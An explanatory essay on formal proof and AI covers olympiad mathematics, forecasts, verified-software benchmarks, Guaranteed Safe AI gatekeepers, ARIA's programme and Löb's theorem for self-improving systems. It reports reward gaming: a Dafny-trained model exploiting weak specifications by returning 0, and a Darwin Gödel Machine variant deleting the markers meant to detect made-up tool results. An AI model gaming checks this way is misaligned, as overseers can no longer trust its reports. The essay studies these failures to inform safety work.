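A stronger claim, that neural networks cannot reason reliably without a symbolic component, fits the evidence less well. OpenAI's 2025 model wrote five complete olympiad proofs with no such component running while it solved the problems. The claim remains plausible for proofs that run to thousands or millions of lines, and people who build these systems tend to use both approaches. *DeepMind and OpenAI models solve maths problems at level of top students* (Castelvecchi, 2025) quotes Google DeepMind's Thang Luong, who has worked on both, as saying that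 the two approaches "could converge together".

### More proofs than people can read

A more modest argument for proof systems applies however AI learns. AI can now produce proofs much faster than mathematicians can read them, so people will need machines to check the results. One referee spending two weeks on each of OpenAI's 722 papers would need about 28 years.

Readers can also take a long time to find mistakes. The *Annals of Mathematics* published another incorrect paper in 2004. Someone found a counterexample to its main result in 2006, but the journal did not retract the paper until 2023, as Ju and Dong recount. When each new AI result can build on hundreds of others, one such error could affect many later results before anyone notices it.

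Trained graders are the obvious alternative to a proof system. DeepSeekMath-V2 shows they can work for competition proofs, and AI models helped readers find problems in Masullo's 940-page draft within hours. Graders also have an advantage over Lean because they check the argument a person will read, rather than a translation that may prove something slightly different.

It is hard to know when to trust a grader. If it reports a specific mistake, a mathematician can check that line. If it reports none, the proof may still contain a mistake that the grader missed. Running the grader 64 times helps with random slips, but not with errors that every run misses. With a formal proof, other people can rerun the check using independently written programs.

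Formal verification looks close to indispensable as the final check on very long AI-written proofs. People still have to make sure that the statement is right, and a certificate does not show which results are worth reading. Friedman objects that OpenAI's problems counted as "solved" on the day of the release, before mathematicians could study the solutions.

This argument supports a much narrower conclusion than the one about training. It gives people a reason to want formal proofs from AI that is already strong at mathematics. An AI system could be just as capable without them, but its users would have less reason to believe its results.

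### What forecasters expected

Forecasters expected AI to take much longer to win an IMO gold medal. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* includes a record of the median predicted date:

| Date of forecast | Predicted year of first AI gold |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 |
| July 2022 | 2029 |
| July 2023 | 2028 |
| July 2024 | 2026 |

Wei's forecast was no better. In 2021, when his doctoral adviser asked him to forecast AI's progress in mathematics, he predicted that by July 2025 AI would score 30% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with short answers, and he thought other people were too optimistic. In July 2025, he announced OpenAI's gold-medal score.

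In February 2022 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers known for their work on risks from advanced AI, recorded a bet on the same question. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI system could win gold by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem.

AI won gold, so Yudkowsky was right about the medal, but it did not solve the hardest problem, as Christiano had suspected. The result was only mild evidence for Yudkowsky's judgment in general, because he had given a gold medal about twice the probability that Christiano had. Christiano had agreed in advance that a win would count as one "bit" of evidence for Yudkowsky, which is enough to double the odds.

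Christiano had also said that after a full win he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a very rapid takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would raise both by less for a gold medal without the hardest problem.

Many forecasters also expected formal proof to play a bigger part. The IMO Grand Challenge was to build an AI system that could read and answer problems in Lean. Lean researchers announced it in 2019, and the bet borrowed its rules. *AlphaProof and the IMO*, written before the 2025 contest, suggested that AlphaProof might be easier to improve than other systems because it had a formal verifier. Formal systems improved, but general language models improved faster and won gold first.

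After the 2025 results, several mathematicians still doubted that this success would soon extend to research. Buzzard called it an open question whether machines would move beyond problems that high-school techniques can solve. Daniel Litt, a mathematician impressed by the medals, wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon, but Claude and Alpöge produced one 16 months later.

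Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, argued in 2020 that autoformalization was a promising path to general reasoning. In his proposal, an AI system would learn to translate mathematical texts into formal language, prove more and more of what it read, and use the checked proofs to improve itself. He was right that AI would learn to formalize mathematics on a large scale, and within six years it had formalized textbooks and famous theorems. But the order was largely the reverse of what he proposed. General language models became strong at reasoning first, and developers then used them to translate the mathematics.

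## Proving that AI-written software is correct

Language models write both proofs and programs faster than people can review them. Google reported in 2025 that AI was writing more than 30% of its code. A proof checker can help with programs too, because people can state and prove theorems about them.

### Stating what a program should do

Proving a program correct takes a specification, an implementation and a proof. The specification is an exact statement of what the program is supposed to do, and the implementation is the code that runs. The proof shows that the code gives an allowed output for every allowed input. Take this short Lean program, which sorts a list of whole numbers:

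```
def insertOne (x : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => [x]
  | y :: ys => if x ≤ y then x :: y :: ys else y :: insertOne x ys

def sort : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => []
  | x :: xs => insertOne x (sort xs)
```

Here `[]` is the empty list, and `x :: xs` is a list that starts with `x` and continues with `xs`. The program sorts everything after the first number, then inserts the first number where it belongs.

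An obvious specification is that the output is sorted, meaning that no number is larger than one that comes after it:

```
∀ xs, (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
```

This is inadequate. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list also satisfies it, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. The specification also has to require that the output is a rearrangement of the input:

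```
∀ xs, (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
```

The second condition covers how many times each value appears, so a program cannot turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. It would not be enough alone either, since a program could satisfy it by returning its input unchanged.

The proof is by induction on the length of the list. An empty list is already sorted. If `sort` handles `xs` correctly, `insertOne` puts `x` in front of the first number that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. This keeps the list in order and adds exactly one number, so `sort` also handles `x :: xs` correctly. The theorem covers every possible list, not just the sample a test suite would check. The theorem does not cover speed, and this program is very slow on long lists.

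Weak specifications also occur in published benchmarks. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem about finding the cheapest way to win an election by paying voters. The problem's formal specification required only that the cost was not negative, did not exceed the price of paying everyone, and was zero in a few simple cases, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it.

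### From person-years to model calls

Until recently, such proofs took so much work that few projects attempted them. The best-known examples are seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code. According to Thakur and colleagues, seL4 took more than 20 person-years. Its original proof, finished in 2009, had about 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C. CompCert took roughly six person-years and 100,000 lines of specification and proof.

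In 2025, general-purpose language models could usually write the code but rarely the proof. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, tested them on 189 small tasks in Lean, and CLEVER has 161. The table shows the best scores that general-purpose models reached in these two studies, with one attempt per task on VERINA and ten minutes per task on CLEVER:

| Benchmark | Code passed tests | Correct specification | Correctness proof |
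|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 72.6% | 52.3% | 4.9% |
| CLEVER | 83.2% | 1.9% | 8.7% |

The specification scores differ so much partly because CLEVER requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a hidden one written by a person, while VERINA can fall back on tests. The only CLEVER problem that any model completed at every stage was adding two integers.

Systems built for proving did better on VERINA. Ye and colleagues found that Goedel-Prover-V2 completed 11.2% of the proofs in one attempt, and that the best success rate rose to 20.1% with 64 rounds of revision using Lean's feedback. De Moura reports that Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, had reached 96.8% on VERINA by January 2026.

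Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models a specification and asked for code and a proof that the code meets it. They call this task vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where a model writes code from a loose description without a proof.

Scores on the Lean part of their benchmark rose sharply within a year. In 2025 GPT-5 solved 22.5% of a selection of 423 tasks, including VERINA's. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, gave the same tasks to GPT-5.4. With five tries and no reasoning before it answered, it solved 24.6%. Yao then let it reason, build on its earlier attempts and search Mathlib, and it solved 60.3% within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within 50. Most of the gain therefore came from how Yao used the model, although the smaller GPT-5.4-mini solved only 57.0% with the same 50 calls.

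CLEVER scores rose too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three AI agents on it, and the best completed every stage of 59 of the 161 problems. Many of the remaining failures came from flaws in the benchmark. The agents and researchers found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 human-written specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. On problems without such errors, the success rate reached 96.2%, though this figure relies partly on the agents' own judgment of which specifications were valid.

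In some settings, proof is still the bottleneck. *VeriContest* is a 2026 benchmark of 946 problems in the programming language Rust. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92.18% of them but completed only 13.95% of the proofs.

All these tasks are small. The median VERINA program has nine lines and the longest has 38, so the scores are weak evidence about whole applications.

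### How Dafny and Lean differ

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer writes the specification next to the code, and Dafny turns the two into logical statements for an SMT solver to prove. This method adds up the first n odd numbers:

```
method OddSum(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures s == n * n        // the specification
{
  var i := 0;
  s := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n        // hints for the solver
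    invariant s == i * i
  {
    s := s + 2 * i + 1;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

An invariant is a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. The solver checks that both invariants hold at the start, when `i` and `s` are 0, and that each pass preserves them. When the loop ends, `i` equals `n`, so `s` equals `n * n`. The solver does the algebra, but it usually can't find the invariants itself.

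In Lean, a model has to write the proof steps itself, although it can call tactics for routine parts:

```
def oddSum : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => oddSum n + (2 * n + 1)

theorem oddSum_eq (n : Nat) : oddSum n = n * n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ n ih =>
    rw [oddSum, ih]  -- leaves n * n + (2 * n + 1) = (n + 1) * (n + 1)
    ring
```

Dafny mainly requires a model to find the right intermediate facts. Lean also requires it to choose tactics, find lemmas and keep track of the proof state. But Lean shows exactly which goal remains when a step fails, while an SMT solver may give little indication of why it failed. A small kernel also checks Lean's proofs, whereas Dafny users have to trust its translation and the solver.

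Bursuc and colleagues compared these languages with Verus, which adds solver-based verification to Rust. They tested nine models in 2025:

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The tasks differed across languages, so the proof method alone doesn't explain the gaps. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models scored lowest in Lean because most of the Lean they were trained on was mathematics. Proofs in Verus also have to account for details of real machines, such as numbers too large for the space set aside for them.

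### What a model learns from weak specifications

A weak specification does more damage in training than in a test, because a model can learn to exploit it. Tan found this when using reinforcement learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to write verified Dafny. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the verifier and 0.1 if it only compiled. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

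Tan read some of the successful programs and found that many did not solve the intended problem. Tan calls this specification hacking. One specification required only that the answer was not negative, so the model returned 0. Another included a helper function that already calculated the answer, and the model called it. The verifier had worked correctly in both cases.

Tan then used another model to filter out tasks with weak or revealing specifications, which left 1,149 of the benchmark's 2,334 Dafny tasks. A new training run on those tasks ended with an average reward of only 0.097. In a later run, the model could read the verifier's errors and try up to four times, and its programs passed verification on 31.1% of held-out problems. That run also used a 30-billion-parameter model, so the feedback may not explain the improvement. In the training logs, nearly 95% of the successful programs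 passed on the first attempt, and the model often responded to an error by deleting most of its code.

For Lean, Tan left the model unchanged and built a program around it. The program splits a proof into smaller goals, uses Lean's errors to repair the proof, and checks whether it is making progress. With GPT-5.3 Codex, the program raised the number of solved tasks from 12 to 18 out of 26, but the cost per solved task rose from $1.57 to $7.37.

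This approach mostly failed on larger software. Tan built a benchmark from a project to verify curve25519-dalek, a cryptography library that the messaging app Signal uses. On 30 of its tasks, the model solved three with simple repair, five when it also had Lean tools, and two with the full program. The full program often used its budget on subgoals that did not lead to a proof.

### De Moura's case for proof

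De Moura argues that AI systems are good at generating code but that people have little reason to trust it, and that a proof gives them one. He explains in an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that a programmer can write code in Lean, state the properties it should have, and have a machine check the proof that the code has them.

The case for proving software correct is strongest where a rare mistake can do great harm. Testing can miss such mistakes, as it did with a security flaw that stayed in the widely used program Bash for 25 years. AI also makes it easier for attackers to find such flaws. Yao argues that the best defence is to prove that an attack is impossible.

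A common objection is that good specifications are scarce. Few engineers know how to write them, which *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) identifies as a barrier to adoption. The specifications in CLEVER took an average of 25 minutes each to write and another 15 to review, yet about half had arguable errors. AI agents found those errors, so AI can help, but people still have to decide what they want the software to do.

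Specifications are not always easier to read than code. In VERINA, the median specification has four lines and the median program has nine, but the longest specification has 62 lines, while the longest program has 38.

Most software has no agreed specification. Nobody has an exact definition of a good search result or a clear web page. Even CLEVER's short exercises included 13 whose descriptions had more than one reasonable reading. But a partial specification can be useful. A developer who can't define a good photo app can still prove that the app never reads another app's memory. The risk is that people will take "verified" to mean the whole app is correct.

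Another limit is that a proof applies to a mathematical model of a program, and the machine may behave differently. The model can be wrong if an AI system changes the code's meaning while translating it into Lean. *AutoSpec* (2026) reduces this risk by using a fixed procedure to translate Rust into Lean.

Lean itself had a mismatch of this kind. A Lean function has a logical definition, which proofs use, and compiled code, which runs. In September 2026 Trail of Bits reported that the two could give different results on extreme inputs for one function that extracts part of a text. A program that used this function could have had a valid proof and still behaved differently from what was proved.

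The mismatch also allowed the nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. That proof used an optional feature that accepts the results of compiled code as true, and its use appeared in Lean's list of the proof's axioms. Lean's developers fixed a related memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and the mismatch itself within five days.

More proofs can narrow such gaps. CompCert, for example, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the original C program. Every such proof still depends on some description of the hardware.

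### Where verified code is in use

Verified code is most common in small components that many other programs depend on, such as cryptography, compilers and operating-system kernels. Microsoft and Amazon use Verus, according to Tan. Amazon's cloud business also verified Cedar, a language that Cloudflare and MongoDB use for rules about who may access what. The proofs are about a separate version written in Lean. Engineers test the Rust code against this version, but the proofs do not directly cover the Rust code, which is what customers run.

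People wrote most of these systems and their proofs. Con-leche, the proof checker that Claude wrote along with a proof of its correctness, is a rare example of AI-written verified code in regular use. Proof checkers are well suited to formal verification because their specifications are unusually clear.

Nobody appears to have measured how much AI-written code comes with a proof that it is correct. Bursuc and colleagues say that formal verification covers only a "tiny fraction" of all software, and the share for AI-written code is probably tiny too. Models can now prove many small programs correct, but most developers who use AI to write code never ask for a proof.

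## Whether proofs could make advanced AI safe

A proof that a program sorts lists correctly is about the program alone. But some researchers hope to prove things about an AI system's effects on the world, for example that it will not black out a power grid or help anyone make a pathogen.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three parts:

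- The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit.

Many of these designs don't require anyone to understand the AI system itself. The system proposes an action, and a verifier allows the action only with a valid proof that it is safe. Lean's kernel checks AI-written proofs in much the same way.

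Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing is not enough for dangerous systems, because tests cannot rule out failures. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of evaluation.

The guarantee can be probabilistic. For example, a verifier might prove that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding some limit. A weaker guarantee is that an estimate of the risk would become correct if the calculation ran for long enough, although the estimate could be wrong at any given moment.

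### A controller with known physics

Engineers already write exact safety specifications for many automatic controllers. Suppose an AI system drives a car towards a wall and makes one decision per second. The specification is that the car never hits the wall. The world model is the ordinary physics of motion with two limits: each second, the brakes slow the car by at least 5 metres per second, and the engine speeds it up by at most 2 metres per second.

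At a speed of v metres per second, the car needs at most v²/10 metres to stop. If the wall is d metres away, the car can therefore still stop in time whenever v² ≤ 10d. Call this a recoverable state. Each second, a small program checks whether the car would still be recoverable after a second of full acceleration:

```
(v + 2)² ≤ 10(d − v − 1)
```

The left side uses the highest speed the car could reach in the next second, and the right side subtracts the v + 1 metres it could cover in that time. If the condition holds, the AI system can take any action during that second. Otherwise the program brakes. At 20 metres per second, for example, the AI system keeps control only if the wall is at least 69.4 metres away.

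The proof is by induction on the seconds. The car starts in a recoverable state. If the condition holds, the car is still recoverable a second later, because it cannot be going faster or closer to the wall than the program assumed. If the program brakes, every metre of braking reduces v² by at least 10 and 10d by exactly 10, so v² ≤ 10d remains true. The car is therefore always recoverable, so if it reaches the wall, its speed there is zero.

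This proof doesn't depend on how the AI system works, so the system could be a neural network of any size. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, describes a general version of this design in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In that version, an advanced controller stays in charge only while a simpler backup could still rescue the system.

The proof also requires only a lower limit on the brakes' strength, not the exact value. Ammann calls a model built on such a limit a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that can really happen and perhaps some things that can't.

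But the guarantee does not hold if the limit is wrong. Suppose the road is icy and the brakes slow the car by only 3 metres per second each second, instead of 5. The AI system accelerates from 20 metres per second when the wall is 69.4 metres away. A second later the car is travelling at 22 metres per second with 48.4 metres left, but it now needs about 81 metres to stop. The car hits the wall even though the proof contains no mistake.

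For something like a power grid, nobody can write down such a simple condition. One option is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of a system a number that keeps falling as the system settles, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, proposes training neural networks to find such functions. Checking one is much easier than finding it, so the network doesn't have to be trustworthy.

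### The claim that proof is the only route

A year before the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the more ambitious argument, in *Provably safe systems*, that proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They write that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible.

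Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want software to carry a proof that it meets a specification, an idea George Necula developed in the 1990s, and they want hardware that runs only software with such a proof. Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. The design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones that spread the virus would each require a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage.

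As the icy road shows, something "provably impossible" is impossible only according to a model, and an intelligent adversary would look for places where the model is wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that such proofs are feasible, partly because a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. That worry seems minor, since existing physics is extremely accurate for ordinary machines. Wrong assumptions about brakes, sensors or people are much more likely.

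Tegmark and Omohundro also think that malicious AGI will very likely get past safeguards that haven't been proven secure. This is plausible for software connected to the internet, but it doesn't show that only proof can give high confidence in safety. Both later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which treats proofs as one part of a portfolio, alongside testing and research on how neural networks work.

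Either version of the argument needs four premises:

1. People can state precisely what counts as harm.
2. They can model the relevant parts of the world well enough.
3. People or AI systems can find the proof.
4. The guarantee still holds when the system is in use.

Andrew Dickson disputes most of these in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, the most detailed critique of the approach. He does not expect formal verification to provide strong guarantees in the near term against the most serious threats.

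### Specifying harm, and a message that might mislead

The car's specification was easy to write because hitting a wall is a physical event. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a specification forbidding a chatbot from ever giving harmful advice is much harder to write.

Suppose an AI system tells a patient that no study has found that a certain drug causes heart problems. This may be true only because nobody has done such a study. A doctor might think of that, but a patient could easily conclude that the drug is safe. A gatekeeper that blocks misleading messages would need an exact definition of "misleading", and the obvious ones fail:

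| Possible specification | Problem |
|---|---|
| Every sentence is true | The message about the drug passes |
| The reader forms no false belief | Almost any message fails for some reader |
| The AI system does not believe that the message will mislead | Nobody can reliably read a neural network's beliefs |

The world model is just as difficult. Worst-case assumptions were enough for the brakes, but if the model allows readers to draw any conclusion from any sentence, no message passes, not even a useful one. Letting useful messages through would require reliable limits on what a particular reader will infer, which psychology doesn't provide. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked Ammann how anyone could construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. She had already conceded in the post that the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural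 language is too open-ended.

Developers could replace the definition with something measurable, such as how often human raters call a message misleading. But an AI system that optimizes for this score may learn to write messages that mislead the raters too. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is a serious problem, but note that other approaches to AI safety also need to specify what the system should aim for. This is true, but a bad definition is a bigger problem for an approach that promises guarantees than for one that promises only to reduce risk.

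Some dangerous capabilities have simple specifications. For example, a DNA synthesis machine could refuse any sequence that is not on a list approved by biosafety experts. The experts would still have to judge which sequences are safe, but the proof would only need to show that the machine follows the list.

### Whether the world can be modelled

Dickson's central objection is that a proof applies to symbols, and the match between symbols and the world is always approximate. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover. Engineers used formal verification on its Mars landing software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

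He also considers a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. He thinks predicting what a new virus does to a person would require a physical simulation of the virus and the whole body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

Ammann replies that far less is needed. Showing that a virus can't infect people would only require comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. This test would reject some useful sequences, including some gene therapies, but it would not involve predicting the course of an illness.

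Her reply shows how a cautious model can avoid a full simulation, but she accepts that even this smaller task is beyond current biology. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, which Ammann also answers, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls the biological modelling in such proposals "wildly past the state of the art". The protein test also covers only viruses that enter cells, so toxins would need their own specification and model.

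A model can include its own uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is one in a million and the system takes one step per second. The guarantee then holds with a probability of at least 92% for a day, but only 7% for 30 days. The real risk may be much lower, but the proof can't establish that.

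Ammann's answer is to prove safety over short periods and renew the proof before each one ends. This works for the car because it can always fall back on braking. It would not work for releasing a new organism, because nobody can undo the release.

### Finding the proof, and what people can prove about neural networks

The third premise looks much stronger than it did when Tegmark and Omohundro wrote. AI could then prove only fairly simple theorems, but AI systems now write proofs millions of lines long, and proofs about small programs have become routine. Dickson had expected AI to help with the proofs but saw much less sign that it would help with models and specifications, which he considers the harder part.

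Researchers cannot yet produce proofs about the internal workings of large neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro think language models are "far too messy" to verify easily. They propose using neural networks to discover algorithms, then having AI rewrite those algorithms as ordinary programs with proofs.

The best-developed research on networks themselves concerns robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the answer. The simplest method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit computes x − y and another computes x + y − 1, and the output is the first minus the second:

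```
x − y        between  0.3 and 0.7
x + y − 1    between  0.3 and 0.7
output       between −0.4 and 0.4   from the two ranges above
output       between −0.2 and 0.2   exact, because it equals 1 − 2y
```

The method is sound, but its range is twice as wide as the true one because it doesn't account for both units depending on the same x and y. In a deep network, this excess can grow at every layer until the range is too wide to prove anything.

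Exact methods avoid the excess but are much slower. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford extended an SMT solver to handle neural networks and applied it to an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They proved, for instance, that its networks would not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was approaching from straight ahead within certain distances and speeds. Each network had 300 units that could be on or off, giving up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and the solver has to rule out most of them without trying them.

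A statistical method called randomized smoothing works on much larger networks. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the network's most common answer. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that no small enough change to the picture can alter this answer. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, they certified correct answers for 49% of test pictures, allowing only changes no larger overall than shifting one colour value of one pixel by half its range.

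In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved a lower limit on how often a small transformer gives the right answer. Its task was to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running the network on all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs is a valid proof of its accuracy, but a long one. The researchers wrote shorter proofs by working out how the network solves the task, mainly by giving more attention to larger numbers. These shorter proofs usually guaranteed a lower minimum accuracy. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks and found that small approximation errors add up, which would make the method hard to extend to larger models.

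These transformers had only one layer and fewer than 10,000 parameters, while leading language models have many billions. The task also had an exact definition of a right answer. Even with a much better prover, researchers would not know what to prove about a language model that gives medical advice.

### Whether the guarantee survives use

Someone who buys a DNA synthesis machine that comes with a proof has to know that the proof applies to the machine they received. Dickson points out that the machine could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and that someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't see what is running on the server. He concludes that relying on such proofs would require continual physical inspections.

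Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system. This would help, but people would then have to trust the hardware too. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips.

Defenders also recommend monitoring. If sensors on the car detected that braking was weaker than expected, the car could switch to a more cautious model. A critical comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls monitoring an excellent idea but adds that it would be "entirely pointless" if there were really a guarantee. This goes too far, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring can check some of the model's assumptions. However, the sensors may detect the ice too late for the car to stop.

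The hardest part may be getting people to use such a system. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs a global standard under which powerful chips run only software with a proof. A gatekeeper can't protect against an AI system run without one, and developers have already released many capable models for anyone to download.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, started the programme, and Ammann now directs it. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work behind a mathematical gatekeeper, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

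The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) announced that nine teams would develop methods for safety guarantees in particular applications. ARIA had also set aside £18 million for a non-profit organization to develop the machine learning behind the gatekeeper.

It cancelled that part in November 2025. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), AI had advanced faster than expected, so building tools that any future AI system could use made more sense than training a special one. Ammann's 2026 plan adds that an early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also cites the programme's mistaken assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

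The programme, due to end in 2027, now aims to build an open-source toolkit that large groups of AI agents can use to model systems and prove things about them. Its first priority is cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, including work to contain AI agents and protect code on Android devices. It dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications.

So far, the results are mostly foundational, and none is a working gatekeeper for advanced AI. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, many of which develop mathematical languages for describing uncertain systems. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of them.

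The change of direction fits Dickson's objections fairly well. ARIA moved towards software, where specifications are clearest and the world model can be almost exact. But its stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the lack of international agreement. It did not conclude that physical systems are impossible to model, and the 2026 plan still includes energy, transport and medical devices as later goals.

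### Proofs about an AI system that changes itself

A gatekeeper is easiest to trust if it doesn't change. If an AI system rewrites its own code or designs its successor, a guarantee about the old version might not carry over to the new one.

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that would change itself only after proving that the change is useful. His Gödel machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its surroundings, its own code and its goal. While one part of the program works on its task, another searches for a proof that making a particular change now would achieve more of the goal than continuing to search for a better change. If it finds a proof, it makes the change, which can rewrite any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

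Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Its axioms would have to describe its surroundings accurately, and the benefits of most real improvements, such as training a network on more data, can't be proved in advance and have to be found by testing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a deeper difficulty in 2013. Imagine an AI system that takes an action only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. First it has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe, and the natural argument goes like this:

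1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

T can't prove step 2 in general, even though it looks obvious. Löb's theorem, published by Martin Löb in 1955, states that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T already proves P. The original system can therefore establish step 2 only for actions that it can already prove safe. But the point of building a more capable successor is to let it choose actions that the original system has not considered.

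Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose a formal system T proves "if T proves P, then P". Adding "P is false" to T's axioms gives an enlarged system that can prove that T does not prove P. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, because adding "P is false" to T causes a contradiction only if T proves P. By Gödel's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So the enlarged system is inconsistent, which means that T proves P.

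The original system could instead give its successor weaker axioms, because T can prove that some weaker systems are reliable. But each successor would have to build a weaker one, and after enough generations the axioms would be too weak to reason with. Another response is to use probabilities instead of proofs. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a method of assigning probabilities to unproved statements that learns to treat its own future estimates as reliable, but it needs far too much computation to be practical.

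Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, report a related conflict for AI systems that can decline to answer. Under their strict definitions, a system can't be accurate (never making a false claim), trusted (people assume it is accurate) and always at least as capable as a human. For example, suppose a program asks the AI system to predict whether the program will print "yes" or "no". The program then prints the opposite of any prediction, or "yes" if the system declines. Any prediction would be false, so an accurate system has to decline. A person who trusts the system to be accurate can work this out and correctly predict "yes".

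Both results matter less for a gatekeeper than they may seem to. Löb's theorem prevents a system from approving all of its successor's future proofs in advance, but a fixed checker can still examine each proof as it arrives. People can also assume the axioms are reliable, as they already do when they use Lean. The results become a serious obstacle if AI systems also replace the checker and nobody outside the process decides what to trust.

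Current research on self-improvement mostly relies on tests. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, which drops Schmidhuber's requirement for proof. It keeps a collection of programs that use a language model to write code. It repeatedly chooses one and has it edit its own code, then tests the new version on programming tasks. The language model does not change. After 80 rounds, the best program solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20%.

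The researchers also tried to stop the programs from making up results for tools they had not used. One version earned a perfect score by deleting the markers that the researchers used to detect made-up results. Requiring a proof would not necessarily have prevented this. A Gödel machine whose goal was a high score from the detector could have made the same change, because deleting the markers provably achieves that goal.

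### What better provers do to safety overall

Better provers probably make AI somewhat safer on balance, mainly by making software harder to attack. In a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, expert attackers tried to break into systems, including a helicopter with people on board, that used verified components such as seL4. The verified components withstood the attacks. AI could make this kind of verification cheap enough for ordinary software.

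Attackers can use the same tools, because a failed attempt at a proof often reveals an input that breaks the program. Defenders should still have the long-term advantage, since a finished proof rules out a whole class of flaws, while an attacker finds them one at a time. In the meantime, the world runs on old code without proofs, which attackers can target until it is replaced.

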